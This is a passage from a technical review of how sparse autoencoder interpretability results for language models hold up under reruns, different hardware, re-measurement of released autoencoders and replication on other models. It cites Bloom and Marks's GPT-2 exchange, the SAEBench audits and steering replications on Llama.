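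Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes a structured request to a program. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The fine-tuned runs were 0.057–0.061 from the base model, which means fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs. Two runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034–0.038 apart, or about 180 pairs.

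The run-to-run band is the range of distances between reruns. A fine-tuned model falls outside the band if it is farther from the base than any two reruns are from each other. The team repeated the test with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Outside the band |
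|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

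Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the graph more than a rerun did, and a preregistered test found the same result on Llama with a different family of SAEs. The change from DPO was at the edge of the range of variation between reruns, however long the training ran. The change from GRPO stayed within that range, even though GRPO raised the model's accuracy on held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%. A small change common to every run can stay within the range, so Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

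### What four reruns can certify

Four runs are too few to support a tiny p-value for the supervised result, even though the original fine-tuned model's overlap with the base was 17.8 standard deviations below the average overlap between reruns. The p-value is the probability of a result this extreme if fine-tuning had no effect beyond that of a rerun.

If fine-tuning had no systematic effect, the base model would be statistically interchangeable with the four fine-tuned checkpoints. A checkpoint is the odd one out if its distance to each of the other four is greater than any distance among those four. Only one checkpoint can qualify, because if A and B both did, then for any third checkpoint C, the distance A–C would have to be both greater and smaller than B–C. Since all five would be equally likely to be the odd one out, the base's chance would be at most 1/5. The test can therefore show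 only that p ≤ 0.2, however large the gap between the base and the others.

With k runs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(k+1). Four runs give six pairwise distances, but these don't lower the limit because they all come from the same four runs. Reaching the usual 0.05 takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and all 20 fell outside the band, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048. This calculation is a simplification because it counts the base as one more run, when it is actually the starting point of every run.

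Eight runs can be enough to detect a difference between two training recipes. At 29 steps, all four supervised runs had moved farther from the base model than any of the four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and two of them separate the runs perfectly, so p ≤ 1/35. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised runs also used different data and a learning rate ten times as high.

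### A different GPU moved the graph as much as a different seed

After submitting the paper, Chen and colleagues found that the base model's graph differed on another type of GPU. The old and new graphs were 0.0367 apart, about the distance between two training seeds, although the weights, SAE, prompts, code and libraries were the same. They rebuilt four graphs on their original GPU types, and each matched its original exactly, which rules out random variation. The graphs probably differed because GPU types do 16-bit arithmetic slightly differently, which reorders pairs near the cutoff of 10,000.

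The team withdrew its conclusion about an apparent effect of longer DPO training, because several of the paper's comparisons had paired a base graph from one GPU type with fine-tuned graphs from another. In the submitted version, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from zero to two to four as training went from 12 to 29 to 60 steps. When all the graphs were built on one GPU type, the counts were three, one and three, while the supervised result barely changed.

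The team couldn't rebuild the graph for one GRPO checkpoint, which no longer existed, so the band covered five runs instead of six. Retraining would probably not have recovered the checkpoint. When the team repeated a DPO run with the same seed and unchanged code, on another machine with the same model of GPU, the new run diverged from the original. They had also deleted the checkpoints from a later experiment and kept only the checksums, which can confirm that a file is the right one but can't be used to recreate it.

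### Limits of the Qwen study

The full set of comparisons covers one small model, one supervised recipe and general text. On function-calling prompts, reruns varied so much that the method couldn't detect even supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO band mixes runs of different lengths and includes one with a different reward, which widens it and makes a real change harder to detect.

A change in the graph also doesn't show that the mechanism changed, because two features can be active together without one affecting the other. Of the total weight of the pairs that only supervised fine-tuning removed, 63% was in pairs leading to feature 30329, which responds to numbers, whitespace and markup and is active on 62% of tokens. Fine-tuning had not weakened the source features' influence on this feature. Switching them off raised its activation by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the fine-tuned one.

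### When a fine-tuned checkpoint is replaced

If a developer replaces a fine-tuned checkpoint with another run of the same recipe, properties inherited from the base model will probably survive, but a paper about the original checkpoint may have attributed them to the wrong cause. In the GRPO model, for example, the top 1% of layer-22 features received 42.9% of the graph's total weight. Someone who examined only that checkpoint might attribute this concentration to reinforcement learning, but the figure for the base model was 42.7%.

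A claim about what fine-tuning changed is less secure. If supervised fine-tuning replaces about 300 pairs, it makes about 600 changes, counting each removal and each addition, so two runs make 1,200 in total. Their graphs differ by about 180 replaced pairs, which account for 360 changes that only one run made. The other 840 are 420 changes that both runs made, so about 70% of the changes in one run recur in the other. That figure overstates the agreement, because 50% would recur even if the base were just another rerun, as different from each run as the runs are from each other. If a paper lists particular pairs changed by fine-tuning, roughly three in ten can be expected to be missing from the retrained model's list.

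The proportion of changes that recur depends on the training recipe. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, reruns were 0.095–0.126 apart and the distance from the base was 0.308–0.319. By the same arithmetic, about 84% of the changes recur. If the replacement model uses new data or a different training method, the range measured for the old recipe no longer applies.

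A claim about a single feature needs to be tested again on the retrained model, even if the SAE is unchanged. A detector like feature 5441 may still work but need a different threshold, and a feature involved in refusal may no longer be active on the same prompts. Researchers who can't rerun their experiments can still make a sound claim about the checkpoint they studied if they identify its exact weights and don't present the result as a general effect of the training method. Others can check that claim only as long as somebody keeps the weights.

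## What happened when others re-measured released autoencoders?

Two people who measure the same SAE on the same model can get very different numbers, because papers often leave out some of the choices behind a measurement. In a 2024 exchange and two 2026 audits, results changed substantially, and some reversed, even though the SAE files stayed the same.

### A spliced loss that didn't reproduce

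On 2 February 2024, Bloom published statistics for his twelve GPT-2 SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. In the comments, another researcher reported running separate evaluation code on the released weights for layers 1 and 7, which they had picked more or less at random.

The commenter was almost certainly Samuel Marks. The commenter claims the SAE code in a file called `dictionary.py` as their own. That code seems to come from a repository that Marks, Karvonen and Mueller say they developed, in *dictionary_learning*. Someone who goes by Sam announced the repository in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* and named Aaron Mueller as a collaborator.

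Marks ran the test twice, the second time on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used for training. L1 here is the sum of a token's feature activations, and a feature is "alive" if it was active at least once.

| Layer | Statistic | Bloom | Marks, first test | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0 | 14.68 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 1 | L1 | 41.04 | 44 | 40 |
| 1 | Variance explained | 98.37% | 92% | 95% |
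| 1 | Alive features | 83.4% | 54% | 46% |
| 1 | Spliced loss | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| 7 | L0 | 57.29 | 65.4 | 59.2 |
| 7 | L1 | 138.05 | 137 | 125 |
| 7 | Variance explained | 93.08% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 | Alive features | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| 7 | Spliced loss | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

The two sets of measurements roughly agreed on L0 and L1 but not on the loss with the autoencoder spliced in, which was 3.33 in one and 5.95 in the other. GPT-2's ordinary loss is 3.3. At a loss of 3.33, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.6%, compared with about 0.26% at 5.95. Marks put the odds at 50–50 on which side had the bug.

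Marks first suspected padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length. Filler is easy to predict, so counting it would make the loss look too good. Bloom replied that his data had little padding. He had first suspected that he had published the loss from one small batch at the end of training, but the loss stayed low when he recalculated it on more batches. Text he generated with an SAE spliced in also read about as well as usual.

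Bloom then guessed that Marks had used the wrong hook point. But Marks had already checked that the activations matched those from TransformerLens, which also made weight processing an unlikely cause. Switching to OpenWebText brought L0 closer to Bloom's values and made the spliced loss slightly worse, so the dataset wasn't the cause either.

Marks proposed two controls. One was to put the original activations back into the model through Bloom's splicing code, which should give the ordinary loss of 3.3. The other was for Bloom to evaluate one of Marks's SAEs. A much better loss than Marks had measured would mean the two programs were calculating the loss differently, while a much worse one would mean somebody had probably made a mistake in moving SAEs between the codebases.

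Bloom tried the second control, got terrible results, and proposed an explanation that he later withdrew. His code subtracts b_dec before encoding, and he believed that Marks's SAEs weren't designed for this. Undoing the subtraction gave reasonable numbers for the SAE he had loaded. But Marks's code subtracted the bias too, and when Bloom ran the rest of Marks's residual-stream SAEs, the correction helped only some of them.

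Logan Riggs, a third researcher, found the cause. Riggs had loaded Bloom's SAEs and got results close to the published ones, but noticed that the reconstruction became much worse after the first 128 tokens of a text. Bloom had trained and scored the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks's code used much longer ones. When Marks limited the passages to 128 tokens, Bloom's results reproduced. (Bloom's text-generation check could not have caught this unless his samples ran past 128 tokens.)

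### Why the length of the text mattered

GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its position, so at position 300 the residual stream contains a position vector that Bloom's SAEs were not trained on. Pythia encodes position inside its attention calculation and adds no position vector to the residual stream. Marks also trained SAEs on passages of up to 128 tokens, but one of them, a layer-1 SAE for Pythia-70M, showed no such drop on longer text.

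This fits the positional explanation but doesn't establish it, because the training data differed too. Marks used passages of varying length with padding on the left, so the same position in the text could fall at different places in the input. Another commenter thought that learned position vectors and short training passages together caused the problem, and that changing either would be enough to prevent it. Nobody in the exchange tested the two separately.

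Anders (2024) followed up later that month in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. Anders at first checked only positions that were powers of two, and the results past 128 looked terrible. On Riggs's advice, Anders then checked every position and found that the loss stayed fairly low until about 200 tokens. Performance declined gradually, but the decline had looked sudden because the first check included no positions between 128 and 256.

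Both original measurements were correct. Bloom measured how well the SAEs did the task he had trained them for, and Marks measured how well they worked on ordinary documents. Marks suggested reporting the loss at both lengths, which would have helped because neither Bloom's post nor jbloom's model card lists the passage length among the training settings. Neuronpedia now lists it as 128 tokens under *0-RES-JB*. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so a claim about how one of these features behaves late in a long document needs a separate check of the reconstruction there.

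### Other errors found along the way

The comparison also turned up a mistake in Bloom's formula for variance explained. The correct version is

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

where μ is the average activation over the dataset. Bloom's code didn't subtract μ, which makes the denominator too large and the score too high. If the squared error is 10, the variance is 100 and the total squared length of the activations is 200, the correct score is 90%, but the faulty formula gives 95%. Bloom fixed the code and got values very close to his original ones. The error was real but explained little of the disagreement, and someone who had stopped looking after finding it would have missed the problem with passage length.

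Marks's count of alive features was also unreliable, because it used only 8,192 tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 has about a 44% chance of never appearing in a sample that small, and Bloom's post describes features that rare as normal. Marks acknowledged from the start that the count was probably too low.

The mean squared errors were not comparable, because Bloom divided his by a measure of the activations' spread and Marks didn't. Both also averaged the error over the entries of an activation. Marks thought they should have summed it instead; averaging made the errors 768 times smaller for GPT-2 and 512 times smaller for Pythia-70M. Bloom had recorded the mean squared error in his training report, Weights & Biases' *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, but not in the post's table. An edit dated 7 February to Marks's announcement says that its original figures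 for mean squared error were wrong and that the correct ones were much lower.

Someone pointed out the ghost-gradient bug, a separate error in the training code, the day after Bloom published the SAEs. The ghost-gradient method is supposed to pass a dead feature's encoder output through an exponential function so that training can still adjust the feature. Bloom's code applied ReLU first, which turned the dead feature's negative output into zero. The exponential then turned that zero into 1, and no training signal reached the encoder.

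Bloom had credited ghost gradients with the small number of dead features. After more experiments, he concluded that cutting the SAEs from about 50,000 features to 25,000 had hidden the bug, since smaller SAEs have fewer dead features anyway. The published statistics were still valid because they described the released weights. But anyone who adopted ghost gradients because of these results was relying on a method that Bloom hadn't tested.

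### The token where an effect is measured

A feature is usually active on many tokens, so researchers who switch one off to see whether it matters have to decide where to measure the effect. They usually choose the token where the feature is most active.

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the token where a feature is most active depends on the SAE as well as the model. If two SAEs both have a feature for legal language, one might be most active on "plaintiff" and the other on "court" three pages later. Comparing the two features' effects then also means comparing two different places in the text.

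Noël matched features by direction across six released Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Depending on the pair of SAEs, matched features were most active on the same token only 30–48% of the time. Even among features with a cosine similarity above 0.9, the figure was at most about 60%. Noël also switched off each feature by removing only its own contribution to the activation, and measured the effect as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after, which is zero if nothing changes.

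To find out how much this changes measured effects, Noël trained six SAEs on each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model's six SAEs had the same starting weights, and each SAE differed from the basic recipe in at most one choice, such as the learning rate, the number of active features or the order of the data. The shared starting weights were necessary so that a given feature number, such as 500, would mean roughly the same thing in all six, though they would be a flaw in a study of whether features reappear. They also make the SAEs more alike than separately trained ones, so the experiment probably understates the problem.

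Any two of the six SAEs chose the same token for only 13.9% of features on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 3.5% if each had picked at random from the tokens where the feature was active. Noël then split the variation in measured effects into parts. One part is the disagreement between SAEs about particular features, for example when feature A has a larger effect than feature B in one SAE and a smaller one in another. If v_f is the variance between features, v_fs is this disagreement, v_e is the remaining variance and n is the number of SAEs, then

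Eρ² = v_f / (v_f + v_fs + v_e/n)

estimates how well a ranking of features from one set of SAEs would carry over to another set. A value of 1 means perfectly.

| Model | Where Noël measured the effect | Disagreement between SAEs, share of variance | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Each SAE's own top tokens | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma 2 2B | The same tokens for all six | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Each SAE's own top tokens | 11.9% | 0.634 |
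| Gemma 3 1B | The same tokens for all six | 2.4% | 0.767 |

Using the same tokens removed most of the apparent disagreement. The rise in Eρ² isn't separate evidence, since v_fs is in its denominator. But Noël had favoured tokens where all six SAEs were strongly active, which might have hidden some real disagreement. A second rule, which allowed more contested tokens, again gave 0.0% on Gemma 2 2B but 6.3% on Gemma 3 1B. The choice of token therefore seems to explain nearly all of the disagreement in the larger model and perhaps half in the smaller.

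As Noël increased the evaluation text from 96 to 1,536 sequences, agreement on the top token for Gemma 2 2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because each SAE's top token came from a larger set of candidates.

Both models belong to the Gemma family, and the shared-token comparison covers only features that were active in all six SAEs at the same tokens. Noël trained each SAE on 12 million tokens, far fewer than Gemma Scope used. Gemma Scope's fully trained SAEs also pick different tokens, but nobody has yet shown that sharing tokens would remove as much disagreement between them.

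### Five papers and a reversed result

Noël checked how five well-known papers report this choice: Bricken and colleagues (2023), Marks and colleagues (2024), Templeton and colleagues (2024), Gao and colleagues (2024) and Cho and colleagues (2026). Noël concludes that none reports the position, which is slightly too harsh, because the audit's own table lists Templeton and colleagues as using one hand-picked token. The other four don't state a position in the parts Noël reviewed. The audit doesn't record any of the five as dividing the effect by the size of the intervention. It covers only what is written in the papers, and Noël expects that some of the researchers took precautions they didn't write down.

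Noël also tried to reproduce part of the paper by Cho and colleagues, who studied features that respond to a single token. Noël followed their specification for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B but found such features at only 41–44% of the reported rate, and could not explain the gap. Cho and colleagues' main claim, a correlation of 0.81 involving layer depth, held up in a sensitivity check.

Adjusting for the size of the intervention can reverse a result even when the SAE and data stay the same. Noël compared the rarest tenth of an SAE's features with similarly rare features of an untrained SAE. Measured by raw KL divergence, the trained SAE's features had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained SAE's, but this rose to about 1.69 times after Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the activation. Both results were statistically significant. Rare features tend to have smaller activations,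 so switching one off disturbs the model less.

Counting the first token can have an even larger effect on a published statistic. For one Gemma Scope SAE, variance explained was 0.863 without the first token and −3.5 with it. A value of −3.5 means that the squared error was 4.5 times the variance. The first token is the start-of-text marker, and its activation is so large that its error dominates the total. Someone who forgot to exclude this token could easily conclude that the file was corrupt.

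### Two faults in Noël's own pipeline

An earlier version of Noël's paper concluded that a feature's causal importance is not a property of the feature. Noël had measured each SAE at its own top tokens, without saying so, and withdrew the claim after the shared-token test. In the new version, Noël still reports that the position within a feature accounts for 67.4% of the variance. That number comes from the earlier design and the smallest set of texts, so it is less reliable than the comparison in the table.

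Noël also describes two faults in the analysis code, both of which had changed published numbers. The first was that the code calculated confidence intervals with one shared stream of random numbers, so adding an unrelated calculation early in the script shifted every later interval.

The second fault was in how the code sampled features. It drew them from a list of features that were active in all six SAEs, and adding or removing one feature from that list changed the sample almost completely. Noël corrected the sampler and saved new results, but the rest of the analysis still read the old files. One comparison between a small and a large set of texts therefore used two samples with only 7 of 240 features in common, and Noël mistook the difference between the samples for an effect of the size of the text set. The code no longer compares files that share less than 80% of their features.

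Fixing the seed would not have prevented the second fault, because the same seed gives a different sample when the list changes slightly. Saving the list of sampled features would have made the fault easy to spot.

### How reliable are SAE benchmarks?

Many researchers use *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which scores SAEs in eight ways, instead of writing their own tests. Its authors include Bloom, Marks and David Chanin. Chanin later audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) by repeating each one on the same SAE, following scores as SAEs trained, and scoring SAEs on artificial data with known features.

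Two of the six evaluations are forms of sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier on a few SAE features to recognise a concept such as a text's language. The original version uses five datasets, while a later one, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes the classifier more carefully. Autointerp scores automatically generated feature labels by how well they predict the features' activity. RAVEL tests whether changing some features can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switch off the N features most associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers.

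For the first test, Chanin ran every evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If the standard deviation of the five scores is s, the smallest difference between two single runs that counts as reliable at the 95% level is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier of 1.96 adjusted for having only five runs.

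| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference | Chanin's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 | Report |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | Report |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 | Report |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.004 | Report |
| RAVEL, cause score | 0.676 | 0.075 | Avoid |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | Avoid |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | Avoid |
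| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 | Avoid |

At TPP's standard setting, N = 10, the mean score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010. By the same formula, two SAEs would have to differ by 0.039 to be told apart, which is more than the mean score. Noise on three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one from Llama Scope, followed a similar pattern.

A low-noise score can still be useless for choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. On only seven did the differences between variants clearly exceed training noise: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two sae-probes scores and RAVEL's disentangle score. Nine scores ranked a different variant first for each seed. This is weak evidence against any one of those scores, since random picks would do the same 38% of the time. But a paper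 with one run per variant could have reported the wrong winner.

SCR and TPP had worse problems than noise. With N = 500, both scores fell as SAEs trained, so a barely trained SAE would score higher than a finished one. On artificial data with known features, SCR's correlation with SAE quality was +0.65 at N = 10 and −0.64 at N = 500. Even at N = 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends not using either metric. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 for the features the SAEs were large enough to learn.

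Chanin also compared the new runs with the SAEBench team's published scores for a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE. Most scores agreed to within 0.012, and the largest gap was 0.042, for SCR at N = 500. But a reduced configuration of the benchmark gave that SAE an SCR score of 0.208 at N = 10, compared with 0.287 in the full one, because it used fewer datasets. The sae-probes score also differed (0.881 versus 0.806), although Chanin lists no change to sae-probes in the reduced configuration. Some unlisted setting probably differed, because that gap is about nine times the smallest reliable difference in the table.

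Three of the recommended evaluations, sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp, never use the decoder. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that every feature wrote the wrong direction, the scores on these three hardly changed, while RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Anyone who ran only those three evaluations and didn't check the reconstruction error could therefore miss a loading fault that damages only the decoder, like the one in Llama Scope.

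## Do published findings hold on other people's autoencoders?

Re-measuring a finding requires the original files. Several of the best-known SAE findings come from Anthropic models whose weights are private, so outsiders have to repeat the method on a different model with a different SAE. Sometimes the code is missing too. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* is an attempt to find Anthropic's "emotion vectors" in Llama 3.1 8B, based on a paper on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that came without weights or code.

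### Rebuilding Anthropic's first SAE

In 2023 Anthropic reported using an SAE to find interpretable features in the MLP layer of a one-layer language model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, repeated the work in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) on gelu-1l, a public one-layer model with 2,048 MLP neurons. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 features on two billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one GPU, and released the weights.

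The main result held. Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 92% of the layer's benefit to next-token prediction, while replacing them with their average preserved 25%. Six of the first eight ordinary features Nanda looked at seemed interpretable, including one for headline-style capitals and one for phrases like "and I". This check was informal and does not establish the rate across all ordinary features.

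About 60% of Nanda's features were very rare, meaning active on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% in Anthropic's SAE. He suspected the difference came from his simpler method of reviving rare features, which gave them new random weights. The rare features had almost the same encoder direction as each other, and training with a second seed produced nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the model.

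But both seeds used the same training code, which had a bug that failed to keep the decoder columns at length 1, so their agreement doesn't rule out the code as the cause. When Nanda barred the SAE from using that direction, the rare features gathered around a new one. A commenter suggested that they were slowly dying, and so drifting towards whichever direction was active least often. Either way, the claim that an SAE can find interpretable features held on another model, while the share of rare features seems to depend on how the SAE is trained.

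### The coffee feature

In its next major SAE paper, in 2024, Anthropic moved to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper's most famous example was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested the Anthropic paper's two central claims, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that those features can steer a model. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the 32 residual-stream SAEs from Llama Scope, one per layer, with 32,768 features each.

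Ronge and colleagues' counterpart to the bridge feature was feature 9463 at layer 18, automatically labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. They also wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the feature's activation rose with each level. Steering also worked. It changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and steering in the opposite direction removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop.

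More abstract features also behaved as labelled. A feature for regret and sadness turned a cheerful prompt about summer into a sorrowful one, and one for hypothetical phrases filled an answer about photosynthesis with "would have". So the basic procedure reproduced, at least qualitatively.

The layer made a difference. Steering worked best in the middle of the network, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones. Ronge and colleagues describe this as an impression from examples, not a full measurement. Results could also change with a small adjustment to the strength:

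| Feature's label | Prompt | Strength | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | Baseball |
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 1 | Soccer |
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 2 | Tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 0 | Margarita |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 5 | Coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
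| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 8 | Hot tea, then coffee, in faltering grammar |

The switch from baseball to soccer may not mean much. Ronge and colleagues sampled the text with some randomness from a single fixed seed, and any small disturbance can change which of two likely words a model picks. Repeating each prompt with many seeds, and with a random direction of the same length in place of the tennis feature, would show how much of the change came from that feature.

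Context caused clearer problems. A feature labelled as drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". Another, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", so the steering matched what the feature detected even though the label was wrong.

Labels were also poor at telling similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten test phrases for each. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. Some labels were also wrong. For example, a feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

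### How far can Llama test a claim about Claude?

Ronge and colleagues assume weak universality, meaning that models with similar tasks, data and architecture learn similar features. Their successes support the general claim that SAEs can find features that are interpretable and useful for steering. The failures are much weaker evidence about Claude, because Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as each SAE they used, and might separate "coffee" from "coffin".

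The failures do count against assuming that a feature will behave as its label suggests. Ronge and colleagues argue that a few easily found faults are enough to worry anyone who wants to use SAEs in safety-critical settings. That is reasonable, but they chose their examples by hand, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. The study also used Llama Scope, the collection with the loading problem described earlier, and its list of settings doesn't include a reconstruction error that would rule that problem out.

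Even the steering strengths are hard to compare, because "strength 5" could refer to three different interventions. Anthropic sets a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation. In their main text, Ronge and colleagues multiply the feature's current activation by their coefficient, so a feature that is inactive on a prompt stays at zero at any strength. In their appendix, the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector instead.

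Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured the effect of steering strength more systematically. He wanted to recreate Golden Gate Claude, a public demo in which Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature until the model mentioned the bridge in almost everything it said. The demo ran for only 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, so nobody outside the company can test it now. Louapre used an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

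Anthropic steered Claude by setting its Golden Gate Bridge feature to 5 to 10 times the feature's maximum activation. The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum was 4.77, so the same rule gives a strength of about 24 to 48, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The best strength was 8.5, less than twice the maximum. A typical activation vector at that layer has a length of about 15, so Anthropic's rule would add a vector 1.6 to 3.2 times as long. The bridge feature's maximum may have been much smaller relative to the length of Claude's activation vectors, which would explain the difference, but outsiders can't check this.

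Louapre tuned the steering strength on one set of prompts and tested it on 400 others. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and reading fluently. The combined score was 0.44 for steering and 1.67 for telling the model to mention the tower. Holding the feature at a fixed value worked better than adding its vector, the reverse of the result of an earlier benchmark on Gemma models. The demo's effect therefore reproduced more weakly, and its settings did not carry over.

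### The same token in different SAE families

Causal effects are hard to compare across SAEs when it is uncertain which features correspond. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, avoided much of this difficulty by studying features that respond to one word, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. They analysed 3.9 million features from six models and three SAE families: Gemma Scope (which they group with Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs), Llama Scope, and a set of community BatchTopK SAEs.

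To test a single-token feature, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active and measured the change in its token's logit. In 178 of 208 layer-by-layer tests, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing other features of similar strength. That part of the finding held across all the families.

They also used the logit lens to test whether the rest of the model depended on the feature. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation to show which tokens rank highest there. A layer "anchors" later ones if removing its features changes the logit-lens reading in those later layers. A token "recovers" if its rank after the removal is within about twice its original rank at the same layer, with some allowance for tokens near the top. High recovery suggests that other features carry the same information.

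| Model | SAE family | Layers that anchor a later one | Tokens that recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

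Cho and colleagues conclude that features matter causally in Gemma Scope and BatchTopK but are redundant in Llama Scope. Their abstract presents this as a comparison on the same base model, but the results don't support that description. They tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, which is based on Llama, so the difference could come from the model, the SAEs or a loading fault. Removing a Llama Scope feature lowered its token's logit by a median of 0.37 on Llama, compared with 0.0024 for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B. Logits from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the Llama Scope features did have an effect, and "redundant" here means only that the token kept roughly its rank.

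The better evidence comes from comparing Gemma Scope with BatchTopK SAEs on the same models. In 627 cases, both had a feature for the same token at the same layer. The BatchTopK features had about 1.8 times as much effect on later layers as the Gemma Scope features, while recovery was nearly the same (67.5% and 65.6%). The number of later layers a feature affected matched in 93% of cases for code and mathematics, but in only 29% for function words such as prepositions.

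In the most striking example, removing the layer 22 feature for "al" lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with the Gemma Scope autoencoder and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK one. But Neuronpedia labels the Gemma Scope feature "the word et" and the BatchTopK feature as the citation abbreviation "et al.", so even in this simple case the two features may not be quite the same.

The activation function doesn't seem to explain the differences. BatchTopK features had a larger effect than those from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, but when Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same size at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the JumpReLU features had the larger effect. They suspect that the training recipe accounts for the difference. The effect also depends on sparsity. As k rose from 25 to 100 in the TopK SAEs, the average drop in the logit shrank from 0.152 to 0.036. Readers therefore can't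 tell from an SAE's family how much a feature will matter, and anyone who applies a causal claim to another SAE should repeat the ablation there.

### When a matching direction is never active

Replicators usually look for a feature's counterpart by comparing decoder directions. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether a good match also behaves correctly, using a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The model learned to represent 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the model's activations and matched each known feature to the nearest decoder column. Bal then presented each known feature alone 500 times to see whether its match ever activated.

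| Run | SAE | Known features with a cosine of at least 0.9 | Matches never active |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
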